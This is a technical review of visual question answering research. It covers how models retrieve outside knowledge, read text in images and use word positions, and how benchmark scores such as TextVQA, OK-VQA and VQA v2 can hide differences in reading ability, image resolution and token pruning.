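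The agent's training on one benchmark carried over to the other. An agent trained only on InfoSeek scored 44.3% on Encyclopedic-VQA, and one trained only on Encyclopedic-VQA scored 48.4% on InfoSeek. Both scores are within a point of those achieved by the agent trained on both.

DBAgent answered 5.4% of the test questions without searching and got 69.7% of those right. When it made two text searches before answering, it was right 41.1% of the time. Accuracy was lower when the agent searched longer, most likely because it did so on harder questions.

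### Rare subjects and wrong pages

Knowledge stored in a model's weights works well for OK-VQA because many of the facts it tests are common. It works much less well for questions about specific subjects, such as a particular species of fish. In tests by Ma and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 21.2% on Encyclopedic-VQA from its weights alone and 43.6% with their lookup method, IBA ("identify before answer"). On InfoSeek, the score rose from 25.5% to 37.2%.

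IBA is a fixed procedure rather than an agent. It finds the 20 Wikipedia articles whose pictures look most like the photograph, and the model picks the three most likely names from the list. A separate program then ranks the sections of those articles by how well they fit the question, and the model answers from the top-ranked section.

On Encyclopedic-VQA questions for which the right article was available, GPT-5.2, a model from 2025, named the subject of the photograph in 23.4% of cases unaided and in 58.0% when given a list of 20 names to choose from. Guessing from the list would be right about 5% of the time, so it explains little of the gain. Ma and colleagues compare the model's difficulty to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. The model has learned something about the walleye but can't produce its name, and without the name it is hard to recall or search for other facts about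 the fish.

Lookup systems can also retrieve the wrong page. Image search alone ranked the right article first for only 13.4% of Encyclopedic-VQA questions and in the top 20 for 48.8%. Systems answer far less accurately when they identify the wrong subject or page. Ma and colleagues compared IBA with another lookup system, EchoSight, on questions where the right article was available. IBA scored 88.2% when both systems identified the subject correctly, but 23.9% when only EchoSight did. Similarly, 70.4% of DBAgent's answers were right after a correct search, and 88.6% were wrong after an incorrect one. DBAgent's InfoSeek score also fell from 63.3% to 48.7% when the collection grew from 10,000 to 100,000 articles, which added many more wrong pages that it could retrieve.

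Extra material can make a model less accurate. A LLaVA model scored 13.3% on Encyclopedic-VQA when answering from its weights alone. When Ma and colleagues gave it five articles with their pictures and told it to use the most relevant one, its score dropped to 4.0%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 21.2% to 34.3% in the same test, so whether the material hurts depends on how well a model can ignore irrelevant articles.

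Models can still fail when they have the right page. When Chen and colleagues gave DBAgent the correct Wikipedia page, it scored 62.1% on InfoSeek. In the remaining cases, it failed to find or use the fact on the page, or its answer didn't match the expected wording.

Lookup makes errors easier to trace because a person can check the passage behind an answer, whereas a model that answers from its weights leaves no such record. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-3 to explain its answers by continuing the phrase "This is because", and it gave sensible reasons, such as that the first steam locomotive dates from 1804. But GPT-3 wrote these explanations after answering, so they may not reflect how it reached the answer.

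## How do models read text and use its position?

The information needed to answer a question about the word on a plane's tail is in the picture, but the model has to turn pixels into characters to read it. The first TextVQA models left this to a separate OCR system and only chose among the words it returned. Later models learned to read text directly from the pixels.

### LoRRA: copying a word from the image

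Singh and colleagues published a model along with their dataset and named it LoRRA, for "Look, Read, Reason & Answer". The OCR system Rosetta first supplies up to 50 tokens from the image. LoRRA then takes four steps:

1. Turn the question into a vector.
2. In the image branch, weight the regions of the image by their relevance to the question, average their features, and multiply the result by the question vector, element by element.
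3. In the OCR branch, do the same with the vectors of the OCR tokens.
4. Feed both results into an output network, which scores N + M possible answers.

N is the number of answers on a fixed list, and M is the number of slots for tokens from the image. The best version had 3,996 listed answers and 50 slots. If a slot gets the highest score, LoRRA copies the token in it, which can be a name that never occurred in training. The average computed in the third step doesn't show which token received the most weight, so LoRRA also passes the 50 weights to the output network.

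Singh and colleagues built the model up from Pythia, the general VQA model that could not read:

| Version | Validation score |
|---|---|
| Pythia without OCR | 13.04% |
| OCR tokens as input, answers only from a fixed list | 18.35% |
| OCR tokens as input, answers only by copying | 20.06% |
| Full LoRRA, answers from either source | 26.56% |

OCR tokens helped even when the model could not copy them, presumably because a token such as "lg" helps it choose the same brand from the list. The version that could only copy did slightly better, although it could hardly ever answer "yes". Allowing both listed and copied answers added another 6.5 points, so each source must have supplied answers that the other lacked. On VQA v2, where few questions involve reading, adding LoRRA to Pythia raised the score by only half a point.

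LoRRA can output only one token, but 8.9% of TextVQA's questions require several tokens joined together. It also has no information about where a word is, as Kant, Batra and colleagues (2020) note in *Spatially Aware Multimodal Transformers for TextVQA*.

### M4C: building an answer word by word

*Iterative Answer Prediction with Pointer-Augmented Multimodal Transformers for TextVQA* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2019) addressed both problems with M4C, a model that puts the question's words, up to 100 detected objects and the OCR tokens into one transformer. In a transformer, each item can draw information from all the others, so the vector for "jet" can include information from the tail it is printed on and the word "tail" in the question.

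M4C describes each OCR token in four ways: a word vector, its appearance (such as font and colour), the characters it contains, and its position. The position consists of four numbers:

[x_min / W, y_min / H, x_max / W, y_max / H]

The x and y values are the edges of the box around the word, and W and H are the image's width and height. If a word spans pixels 480 to 600 across and 80 to 120 down in a 960 by 800 image, its position is [0.5, 0.1, 0.625, 0.15].

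M4C then writes its answer one word at a time. At each step it scores 5,000 common answer words and every OCR token, adds the best one to the answer, and uses that choice as input for the next step. It stops when it selects an end marker or after 12 steps. The score for copying token n at step t is

score = (A z_n + a) · (B d_t + b)

where z_n is the token's vector after the transformer has processed it, d_t is the vector for the current step of the answer, and A, B, a and b are learned. LoRRA scores numbered slots, so the order of the tokens affects its output. M4C scores each token by its own vector, which removes this dependence.

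One example question requires reading the light sign in the farthest window on the right. LoRRA answered "exit", while M4C joined two tokens to give the correct answer, "bud light". M4C can also combine text copied from the image, such as "McDonald's", with a word from its vocabulary, such as "burger".

Hu and colleagues added the improvements one by one:

| Version | Validation score |
|---|---|
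| LoRRA | 26.56% |
| M4C's transformer, with one-step answers | 29.55% |
| Plus a pretrained language model for the question | 30.15% |
| Plus an English-only version of Rosetta | 31.28% |
| Plus each token's position | 33.32% |
| Plus each token's appearance | 34.38% |
| Plus each token's characters | 35.70% |
| Plus word-by-word answers | 39.40% |

Position added two points, and word-by-word answers added almost four, the largest gain from any single change.

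Hu and colleagues found that OCR failure was a major cause of M4C's remaining errors. In a question about the time on a watch, Rosetta, the OCR system that supplied M4C with text, missed the digits. M4C answered "3:44", when most of the human answers shown were around 5:40.

### Does it help to know where the words are?

Coordinates tell a model where each box is, but it still has to learn what makes one box "to the right of" another. Kant and colleagues supplied such relations directly in a version called SA-M4C. They computed twelve types of spatial relation between objects and words, including "contains" and "is inside". A transformer has several attention heads, which each decide how much one item draws on another. In SA-M4C, each head may use only certain relations:

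weight of item j for item i = softmax((q_i · k_j + b_ij) / √d)

Here q_i and k_j are learned vectors for the two items, d is their length, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The term b_ij is 0 if the items have a relation assigned to that head. Otherwise it is minus infinity, which makes the weight zero. For the question "What is the letter on the player's hat?", a head assigned to "contains" can link the hat to the letter on it.

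SA-M4C scored 45.4% on the validation set, compared with 43.8% for an improved M4C with the same inputs and number of parameters. On the test set, the scores were 44.6% and 42.4%. In a smaller comparison, M4C scored 42.70% with ordinary attention, 42.09% with randomly assigned spatial relations, and 43.80% with the true ones. Limiting each item to its nine highest attention weights, with no spatial rule, gave 43.26%, so about half of the 1.1-point gain over ordinary attention may come from narrower attention rather than spatial knowledge.

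The benefit was larger on questions that mention a position. Of the 5,000 validation questions, 709 contained a spatial preposition, and SA-M4C beat M4C by 2.83 points on these. Its lead was 4.62 points, or about 19 questions, on the 409 of them whose answer was among the OCR tokens. Switching M4C from Rosetta to Google's OCR system raised its overall score by 2.4 points, more than the spatial relations did.

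In *LaTr*, Biten, Litman and colleagues (2021) taught a model about layout by training it on scanned documents. They started with the language model T5 and added position vectors to each word's vector, representing the corners, width and height of the box around the word. They then hid groups of words on 64 million pages from an archive of industry documents and trained the model to restore the missing words from the surrounding text and a loose box showing where they had been. The documents have many more words than photographs do, in varied layouts such as forms, tables and letters, though they don't contain things like shop signs or aeroplanes.

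They also tested how much each kind of information contributed:

| What LaTr received | Validation score |
|---|---|
| The question only | 11.18% |
| The question and image features | 11.74% |
| The question and OCR tokens in random order | 41.77% |
| The question and OCR tokens in reading order | 50.37% |
| The same, with coordinates | 51.22% |
| The same, with coordinates and image features | 52.29% |
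| Coordinates but no image features, after training on documents | 57.38% |
| Coordinates and image features, after training on documents | 58.03% |

Reading order is a simple form of position, since the OCR system lists words from left to right and top to bottom. It added almost nine points, probably because it keeps the words of a name or phrase together. Exact coordinates added less than one point at first. Training on documents then added six points, which Biten, Litman and colleagues attribute to the model learning to connect layout with language. This is plausible, but the training also gave the model a lot of OCR text to learn from, and the table doesn't include a model trained on the same pages without coordinates.

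In these comparisons, image features added only about half a point to a point. When LaTr also trained on ST-VQA's questions, these features again added about half a point, but features from an object detector lowered the score by about the same amount. Biten, Litman and colleagues suggest that most TextVQA questions can be answered from the words and their layout, though they still think that vision matters for the task and that the benchmarks fail to show it. The choice of image features in the table may partly explain the small gains. They came from a network trained to classify whole pictures, and its weights stayed fixed while LaTr learned to answer questions. Such features may represent a plane well without showing exactly which word is near the star.

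### A good reader of bad transcripts

Some of the largest gains of this period came from changing the OCR system, which is separate from the question-answering model. M4C scored 39.40% with Rosetta and 47.84% with Amazon's OCR system. The same change raised the base version of LaTr from 48.38% to 58.03%.

Copying models are especially vulnerable to OCR errors. Fang, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Escaping from Language Bias and OCR Error*, show an image in which the OCR system misread "georgia" as "georgh". The model copied the mistake, although "georgia" was on its fixed list. In their other example, the error comes from the training data instead. A model answers "dell" to a question about a laptop's brand because that word often appears with "brand" and "laptop" in training.

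LaTr can correct some OCR errors because it writes answers from pieces of words instead of copying whole tokens. It also depends less on a fixed vocabulary. With Amazon's OCR, M4C scored 12.7 points lower on answers outside its 5,000-word vocabulary than on answers within it, while the gap for LaTr was 1.6 points. But if the OCR system misses a word completely, LaTr has to predict it from the context.

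### Reading directly from pixels

A model that reads text directly from pixels may be able to read text that an OCR system would miss. But learning to read is difficult, because TextVQA's 34,602 training questions provide very little practice.

In *PreSTU*, Kil, Changpinyo and colleagues (2022) trained a model to read text in images using a task called SplitOCR. They ran Google's OCR system on 13 million web images and split the text from each image at a random point. The model received the image and the first part of the text, and had to produce the rest. This required it to find the text it had not been given and read it from the image. SplitOCR worked better than having the model produce all the text from the image alone.

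They then trained the model on TextVQA, with and without OCR tokens in its input:

| Earlier training on reading | Score without OCR tokens | Score with OCR tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 45.2% |
| SplitOCR | 39.4% | 55.6% |
| SplitOCR, then ST-VQA questions | 44.3% | 56.7% |

SplitOCR doubled the model's score when it had no OCR tokens. Without them, the best version came within a point of the untrained version that had them. OCR tokens still added 12 points to the best version's score, so this fairly small model had not learned to read as well as Google's system. It had also learned from that system's output, so an OCR system can influence how a model reads even when it isn't used to answer the question.

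SplitOCR training helped only when there was enough data. With 130,000 training images, the model scored 42.3% with OCR tokens, less than with no SplitOCR training. The score rose to 50.6% with 1.3 million images and 55.6% with all 13 million. Kil and colleagues also report results for GIT, a family of models trained without a special reading task. A small version trained on 20 million image-text pairs scored 37.5%, while GIT2, a much larger model trained on 12.9 billion, scored 68.4%. Some of that difference comes from model size, but a model can evidently learn to read from enough ordinary web data.

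Practice is of little use if the letters are too small to make out. Kil and colleagues varied the input resolution during SplitOCR training and then trained every version on TextVQA at 640 by 640 pixels:

| Resolution during SplitOCR training | TextVQA score |
|---|---|
| 224 × 224 | 47.1% |
| 384 × 384 | 50.2% |
| 480 × 480 | 53.1% |
| 640 × 640 | 55.6% |

At 224 by 224 pixels, a common image size for vision models at the time, the training raised the model's score by only two points, from 45.2%.

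Many vision encoders accept only images of a fixed size, so newer models often cut a large photograph into tiles. Suppose the encoder takes squares of 400 by 400 pixels and the photograph measures 1,200 by 800. Shrinking the photograph to fit would reduce letters 30 pixels tall to 10 pixels, but cutting it into six tiles keeps them at full size. *Molmo2* (2026) combines the two methods by giving the model a shrunken copy of the whole image, which shows how everything fits together, and up to 24 detailed crops. The crops overlap, so a word cut off at the edge of one may be complete in the next. Each crop adds vectors for the language model to process, so Molmo2 reduces their number by merging each block of four patches into one vector.

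Tiling is not the only way to keep small text legible. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL* (2025) compares it with giving the encoder the whole image at once:

| Image input | TextVQA | OCRBench | OCRBench-V2, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tiles | 85.6% | 84.5% | 61.4% |
| Whole image at its original size | 84.6% | 82.8% | 57.6% |
| Whole image, resized to the dimensions used for tiling | 86.2% | 85.3% | 57.6% |

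OCRBench and its successor, OCRBench-V2, test reading more broadly than TextVQA. On TextVQA, resizing the whole image affected scores more than cutting it into tiles, and the resized whole image scored highest. On the harder OCRBench-V2, tiles still scored almost four points higher than the resized whole image.

### What is lost without a separate OCR system

Models usually do better on documents when given the image rather than a transcript. *Text, Pixels, or Both?* (2026) reports a large gap even when the OCR is strong. The image shows layout, colour and emphasis, and it contains any words the OCR system missed. The five OCR systems tested on CORD, a set of receipts, recovered between 47% and 88% of the words.

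However, a separate OCR system is often more literal than a vision-language model (VLM), which may replace an unlikely word with a likely one, for example by reading "prbolem" as "problem". In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) measured this by altering about 5% of the characters in otherwise clean documents and asking 15 systems to transcribe them. The altered text was perfectly legible, so the systems had no need to guess.

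In English, the alterations raised the word error rate of two traditional OCR systems by at most 0.72 percentage points, and that of general vision-language models by up to 6.9 points. When the researchers scrambled the letters inside words, the traditional systems never restored the normal spelling. Qwen3.5-4B did so for 27% of the scrambled words, and olmOCR-2-7B, a vision-language model made for transcription, for 59%. Gemini-3-Flash never did, so vision-language models can avoid this common weakness.

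The alterations also caused errors in nearby unaltered words. With scrambled words on the page, Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on the unaltered words was 7.3 times as high as on the original documents. For the traditional systems, the largest increase was 2.7 times.

These were printed pages with artificial misspellings, so the percentages don't apply to photographs. On TextVQA, however, the same tendency can help with the partly hidden "intel" and hurt with a licence number such as "cu58 ckk", where an unlikely string is correct. Lee and colleagues raise a similar concern about legal and medical documents, which may require an exact transcription.

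Errors are also harder to trace when a model reads pixels directly. An OCR system leaves a list of words and boxes that a person can check, but a model that reads pixels may return only "jet", which it could have read on the tail or guessed from the look of the plane. A TextVQA answer doesn't show where the model found the text. *Q-Mask* (2026) introduces a test, TABench, that checks reading and locating separately. In half of its 5,450 queries, a model has to read the text in a given region, and in the other half it has to find the region that contains a given text.

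### From 27% to 86%

The scores in this table come from the papers cited in this section. Some models had extra training data or better OCR systems, so the table is not a controlled comparison.

| Year | System | Main change | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | LoRRA | Copies one OCR token | 26.56% | 27.63% |
| 2019 | M4C | Builds answers word by word | 39.40% | 39.01% |
| 2020 | SA-M4C | Uses explicit spatial relations | 45.4% | 44.6% |
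| 2020 | TAP | Trains on text in images before answering questions | 54.71% | 53.97% |
| 2021 | LaTr | Trains on document layouts | 61.05% | 61.60% |
| 2022 | GIT2 | Reads pixels, with very large training data | 68.4% | 67.3% |
| 2022 | PaLI | Larger still, with OCR as one training task | – | 73.1% |
| 2025 | Nemotron Nano V2 VL | Whole image at a chosen size | 86.2% | – |
| 2026 | Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | Also processes video and sound | 85.1% | – |

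TAP used M4C's architecture, and much of its gain came from training. *TAP* (2020) reports an increase from 44.50% to 49.91% with the same network and data. The rest of the gain came with additional data.

People scored 85.01% on the validation set, slightly below both Nemotron models. The 2025 model leads by 1.2 points, equivalent to full credit on about 60 questions. Both are fairly small open models, and their scores may understate what the strongest models of 2026 can do. Another recent model, Qwen3-Omni, is below the human score at 81.7%, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026).

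A model can beat the human score without reading better than a person, because VQA accuracy measures agreement on wording as well as reading. Suppose ten people read the same sign correctly. Six write "bud light", three write "bud light beer" and one writes "budlight". Each person is scored against the other nine, so the first six get full credit, the next three get two thirds, and the last gets nothing. Their average is 80%, while a model that answers "bud light" gets 100%.

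A model can learn which wording is most common, especially if its developers train it on TextVQA questions, as Qwen-VL's did. A model that always gave the most common human answer would score at least 91%. Across the whole dataset, that answer earns full credit on the 22.8% of questions where all ten annotators agree, and at least 0.9 on a further 75.1% where at least three agree. The human score of 85% therefore measures how well a typical annotator matches the others, and a model could exceed it without reading better than people do.

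The Nemotron results also suggest that the form of an answer matters. Writing out reasoning before answering lowered the 2026 model's TextVQA score from 85.1% to 81.0% and the 2025 model's from 85.4% to 76.1%. On OCR-Reasoning, a test that requires drawing inferences from the text, it raised the 2026 model's score from 22.2% to 54.1%. The TextVQA scores may have fallen because the models gave longer or differently worded answers, or replaced a correct first reading with a wrong one. Reasoning is unlikely to have made them worse at recognising letters.

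## What does a general VQA score hide?

In 2019, a model's TextVQA score could double while its VQA v2 score hardly changed. When Singh and colleagues added LoRRA, the component that copies OCR tokens, to the general model Pythia, accuracy rose from 13.04% to 26.56% on TextVQA and from 68.71% to 69.21% on VQA v2.

BAN, which had no reading component, also shows how a general score can hide poor reading. It scored 69.08% on VQA v2, practically level with Pythia plus LoRRA, but only 12.30% on TextVQA, less than half of Pythia plus LoRRA's score. Models could even win the VQA challenge despite reading poorly. Singh and colleagues note that the top entries from 2016 to 2018 all struggled with questions that required reading.

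### Rare skills in an average

An overall score is an average in which each kind of question counts in proportion to its share of the benchmark. If s is the share of reading questions, then

overall accuracy = s × accuracy on reading questions + (1 − s) × accuracy on all other questions

When only the reading accuracy changes, the overall score changes by s times as much, where s is the share of questions that require reading. For VQA v2, Biten and colleagues estimate s at under 1%, and Zeng and colleagues estimate it at 5.7%. If LoRRA had improved reading on VQA v2 by the same 13.5 points as on TextVQA, the overall score would have risen by about 0.1 points on the low estimate and 0.8 on the high one. The actual gain of 0.5 points lies between them. This is only a rough check, since the reading questions in the two datasets may differ in difficulty and OCR tokens can also help with questions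 that don't strictly require them.

Even on the high estimate, a model that got every reading question wrong could make up for it by scoring six points higher on the other questions. Few of the benchmark's questions require specialist knowledge, so a model could make up for lacking it in much the same way.

The usual remedy is fine-grained evaluation, or scoring a model separately on each kind of question. VQA v2's breakdown by answer type doesn't separate the skills that questions require. "LG", "Egypt" and "red" all count as "other", although the first requires reading, the second outside knowledge and the third only a look at the picture. OK-VQA and TextVQA in effect supply two of the missing categories, outside knowledge and reading.

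### PaliGemma 2: one recipe, six versions

LoRRA is one change to one old model, and a family of vision-language models from Google DeepMind allows a better controlled comparison. In *PaliGemma 2*, Steiner, Pinto and colleagues (2024) joined the same vision encoder to three sizes of the language model Gemma 2, producing models of about 3, 10 and 28 billion parameters (3B, 10B and 28B). They trained each size at two image resolutions, 224 by 224 pixels and 448 by 448 pixels. The encoder splits the larger images into four times as many patches. They then fine-tuned the six versions on more than 30 tasks, five times per task, and averaged the results.

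| Benchmark | 3B, 224 px | 10B, 224 px | 28B, 224 px | 3B, 448 px | 10B, 448 px | 28B, 448 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | 83.0% | 84.3% | 84.5% | 84.8% | 85.8% | 85.8% |
| OK-VQA | 64.2% | 68.0% | 71.2% | 64.1% | 68.6% | 70.6% |
| A-OKVQA (free-form answers) | 64.2% | 68.9% | 70.2% | 67.9% | 70.8% | 71.2% |
| TextVQA | 59.6% | 64.0% | 64.7% | 75.2% | 76.6% | 76.2% |

Raising the resolution of the 3B model added 15.6 points on TextVQA and nothing on OK-VQA. Going from 3B to 28B at 224 pixels added 7.0 points on OK-VQA and 5.1 on TextVQA. On VQA v2, the two upgrades gave similar gains of 1.8 and 1.5 points. The standard deviation over the five runs was at most half a point in these rows, so chance can't explain the larger differences.

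A general VQA score can hide large differences in how well models read text and use outside knowledge. The 28B model at 224 pixels and the 3B model at 448 score almost the same on VQA v2 (84.5% and 84.8%), but the 3B model leads by 10.5 points on TextVQA (75.2% against 64.7%), and the 28B model leads by 7.1 on OK-VQA (71.2% against 64.1%). For reading medicine labels, the 3B model is the better choice, and it also takes about a quarter as much compute to train per example.

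The result also holds for models that take similar amounts of compute to train. Per training example, the 10B model at 224 pixels uses 3.7 times as much compute as the smallest version, and the 3B model at 448 pixels uses 4.6 times as much. Their VQA v2 scores are half a point apart, but the 3B model leads by 11.2 points on TextVQA and trails by 3.9 on OK-VQA.

Better reading explains only part of the VQA v2 gain from higher resolution. Even if 5.7% of the questions require reading, a 15.6-point gain on those would add 0.9 points to the total score, half of the actual 1.8-point gain. Sharper images probably also helped with small objects. The 3B model improved from 81.8% to 85.3% on the simple questions in TallyQA, a counting benchmark.

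### Is it really knowledge and reading?

The table only partly supports the conclusion that OK-VQA measures the language model's knowledge and TextVQA measures how much visual detail the model can resolve.

Steiner and colleagues made the 448-pixel models by training the 224-pixel ones on another 50 million examples, with more weight on tasks that benefit from high resolution. They also allowed longer outputs, partly so that the models would learn to transcribe long texts. Some of the 15.6-point difference may therefore come from extra training in reading text.

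The photographs differ too, since TextVQA's larger pictures from Open Images lose more detail at 224 pixels than the COCO photographs behind the other three benchmarks. Steiner and colleagues make a similar point about the text-heavy tasks in general. Their results on other reading benchmarks help to show how much this matters:

| Benchmark | What the model reads | 3B, 224 px | 3B, 448 px | 28B, 224 px |
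|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | Document pages | 39.9% | 73.6% | 44.9% |
| ST-VQA | Text in everyday scenes | 61.9% | 80.5% | 65.1% |
| OCR-VQA | Book covers | 73.4% | 75.7% | 75.3% |

ST-VQA uses other image collections and shows the same pattern as TextVQA, so the pattern isn't specific to Open Images. OCR-VQA is also a reading benchmark, but doubling the width and height of the image added only 2.3 points, presumably because book titles are often large enough to read at 224 pixels. The resolution test therefore measures the reading of small text, which is most of what TextVQA requires.

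On VizWiz, a dataset of questions from blind people, higher resolution raised the 3B model's score by only 1.1 points, from 76.4% to 77.5%. This is surprising because nearly half of the answerable questions involve text. Higher resolution can't fix a blurred photograph, though, and the score also covers unanswerable questions. People who hold a tin up to the camera may also fill the frame with the label, making the text large enough to read at low resolution. A large gain on TextVQA therefore doesn't guarantee a large gain for blind people, whose questions inspired that dataset.

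The larger language model helped with TextVQA mainly when the image was small. It added 5.1 points at 224 pixels but only 1.0 at 448. The larger model is probably better at guessing half-legible words, such as the partly hidden "intel", which matters less when the letters are clear. If so, a good deal of a low-resolution TextVQA score comes from informed guessing.

It is unclear whether a larger language model does better on OK-VQA because it knows more. Results on CountBenchQA, a counting test that requires no outside facts, show nearly the same pattern. The 3B model rose from 81.0% to 82.0% with the higher resolution, while the 28B model scored 86.4% at the lower one. Larger language models evidently have some general skill at handling questions and pictures, which may explain part of the seven-point gain on OK-VQA.

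The 28B model also differs from the two smaller ones in how it was trained. Google trained its language model from scratch, whereas the smaller language models learned partly by imitating a larger model, a method called distillation. Steiner and colleagues suspect that this is one reason the 28B model often improved little on the 10B. At 224 pixels, it still gained 3.2 points on OK-VQA, compared with 0.7 on TextVQA.

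A-OKVQA scores rose by 6.0 points with the larger language model and 3.7 with the higher resolution, which fits its mix of questions about common sense and details of crowded scenes. Both upgrades together added 7.0 points, less than the sum, so some questions must have become answerable with either one. Higher resolution made little difference on OK-VQA, much as stronger ResNets brought only small gains for Marino and colleagues. This doesn't show that recognition is unimportant, because all six versions use the same vision encoder. If the encoder hasn't learned to distinguish two animal species, a sharper picture won't help.

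### The same trade-off in another family

Li, Goyal and colleagues (2024) studied a similar trade-off with different models in *Inference Optimal VLMs Need Fewer Visual Tokens and More Parameters*. They combined the vision encoder CLIP with Qwen-1.5 language models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and varied the number of image tokens. These tokens are the vectors that carry the picture into the language model, and are unrelated to OCR tokens. The encoder always received the image at the same resolution and produced 576 tokens, which a trained layer then compressed to as few as one. The researchers could therefore vary how much of the picture reached the language model without changing the encoder's input.

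They fitted a formula to the average error on nine benchmarks of visual reasoning:

error = (A / N^α) × (B / T^β) + D

N is the number of parameters in the language model, T is the number of tokens it processes, and D is the error that remains no matter how large N and T become. The fitted exponents were α = 0.077 and β = 0.015. Halving the number of parameters raises the reducible part of the error by about 5.5%, while halving the number of tokens raises it by about 1%.

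Compute grows with N times T, so by the formula, nearly all of it should go to the language model. If the text of the question is already stored and needs no further processing, the best number of image tokens is often one. But for tasks that depend on reading, such as TextVQA and DocVQA, Li and colleagues found that it was better to keep as many image tokens as possible and use a smaller language model. A developer who relied on the nine-benchmark average would have built a model that is bad at reading text, even though one of the nine, ChartQA, involves reading charts.

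### Models that see but cannot read

Each PaliGemma 2 score comes from a separate copy of the model, fine-tuned for that benchmark. The copy that scored 71.2% on OK-VQA is not the one that scored 64.7% on TextVQA, and a user would want a single model that can do both. Ganz, Kittenplon and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Models that Can See and Read*, criticise this practice because a model trained for one benchmark learns in advance whether to rely on the scene or on the text. They tested several models on both VQA v2 and TextVQA without retraining them in between:

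| Model | Trained on | VQA v2 | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFA | VQA v2 | 79.85% | 21.47% |
| BLIP | VQA v2 | 76.59% | 23.74% |
| M4C | TextVQA | 27.70% | 47.42% |
| TAP | TextVQA | 18.81% | 53.97% |
| M4C | Both | 59.04% | 48.61% |
| BLIP | Both | 77.39% | 31.48% |
| BLIP with UniTNT | Both | 80.08% | 55.35% |

No model in the first four rows is good at both benchmarks. TAP reads better than M4C but does worse on general questions, so a higher score on one benchmark can come with a lower score on the other. TAP's 18.81% on general questions is lower than the 26.0% that Goyal and colleagues got by answering "yes" to every VQA v2 question. Poor image recognition alone can't explain a score that low. TAP had probably learned to answer with words from the image, which works badly on a benchmark where more than a third of the questions have yes/no answers.

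Training on both datasets more than doubled M4C's VQA v2 score and slightly raised its TextVQA score, which suggests that M4C had mostly lacked suitable training questions. BLIP improved by less than eight points on TextVQA and still read text poorly because it had no OCR system to extract the text.

Ganz and colleagues' UniTNT adds a module that encodes OCR tokens separately and feeds them into the part of the model that writes the answer. It raised TextVQA accuracy by 23.9 points and VQA v2 accuracy by 2.7. They take this as evidence that reading also helps with general questions. Reading probably does help, but by less than these figures suggest. UniTNT keeps the vision encoder's weights fixed during training, and when the researchers let them change, the VQA v2 score was 1.1 points lower. Some of the gain may therefore come from the fixed weights rather than from reading text. In a simpler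 test, the researchers added the OCR tokens to BLIP's text input, which raised TextVQA by 10.6 points and VQA v2 by 0.3. LoRRA had a similar effect on Pythia.

TextVQA's average score also hides how well models combine text with the rest of the scene. Ganz and colleagues went through the benchmark's 5,000 validation questions by hand and found 480 that require both. TAP and M4C scored about the same on these 480, at 35.8% and 35.7%, but TAP led by 56.2% to 47.9% on the other questions. TAP's eight-point lead on the full benchmark therefore came almost entirely from questions that a model can answer from the text alone. UniTNT scored 44.4% on the 480, although its overall score was only half a point higher than TAP's.

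### Removing image tokens

More recent evidence comes from work on making models faster. Processing image tokens takes up much of a language model's computing time, so researchers try to discard most of them. If reading depends on fine detail, discarding tokens should lower scores on TextVQA more than on a general benchmark.

*Can Visual Input Be Compressed?* (Peng, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods of compressing visual input on three model families. The simplest method, removing tokens at random, is the most informative here because it favours no part of the picture. When the researchers cut LLaVA-1.5 from 576 tokens to 192 this way, its score on MMBench, a general test, fell by 5.3% of its original value, while its score on OCRBench, a reading test, fell by 17.9%. With 64 tokens left, the losses were 17.0% and 36.8%. On POPE, which tests whether models report objects that are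 not in the picture, the score rose by 5.1% with 192 tokens. The researchers conclude that reading is the most vulnerable ability, though LLaVA-1.5's score on their other reading benchmark, SEED-Bench-2-Plus, rose slightly. When they removed two thirds of the tokens at random from the stronger InternVL3-8B, its SEED-Bench-2-Plus score fell by 18.5% and its MMBench score by 8.2%.

Scores on general benchmarks may hold up well because, as *Are We Using the Right Benchmark* (2025) reports, questions that need no fine-grained visual understanding dominate the tests commonly used in this field. On ChartQA, methods that select which visual tokens to keep clearly beat shrinking the image, since they can keep the labels and numbers.

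Peng and colleagues did not include VQA v2 or TextVQA. Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Focus-then-Context*, tested both on LLaVA-1.5, and VQA v2 unexpectedly lost more points than TextVQA. With 64 of 576 tokens left, their method, SPpruner, lowered VQA v2 from 78.5% to 73.6% and TextVQA from 58.2% to 55.4%. All six rival methods also lost more points on VQA v2.

One possible explanation is that Zhao and Zhang's test also supplied the words in the picture as text. LLaVA-1.5 scored 47.8% on TextVQA when Zhang and colleagues gave it only the picture, and 59.8% when they added OCR output to the prompt. Zhao and Zhang's starting score of 58.2% is much closer to the second figure. If their prompt did include the words, the model could still read the answer there after losing most of the picture. LLaVA-1.5 also takes in fairly small images, which leaves less fine print to lose.

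Their results for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a newer and larger model, are closer to what one would expect:

| Benchmark | All image tokens | 30% left, SPpruner | 30% left, FastV |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench, English (general) | 86.2% | 84.5% | 80.8% |
| MMStar (general) | 65.5% | 58.6% | 52.0% |
| TextVQA | 76.5% | 73.0% | 65.3% |
| DocVQA | 92.7% | 81.0% | 63.5% |

With either method, scores fell about twice as many points on TextVQA as on MMBench, but they fell more on MMStar than on TextVQA. They fell most on DocVQA, whose pages hold far more text than a typical photograph. So the evidence that removing tokens hurts reading more than other skills is strong for documents and mixed for TextVQA.

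The SPpruner and FastV columns also differ greatly, which makes these drops hard to interpret. In *VPRune* (2026), the best method led the runner-up by 8.5 points on TextVQA after removing 70% of the tokens, while several methods stayed near the full score on a version of POPE. Many tokens aren't needed for any task. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026), Fan, Tong and colleagues found that about 40% carry no information specific to the image. When they removed one group of these from LLaVA-1.5, its general score went from 58.7% to 58.6% and its reading score from 36.9% to 37.2%.

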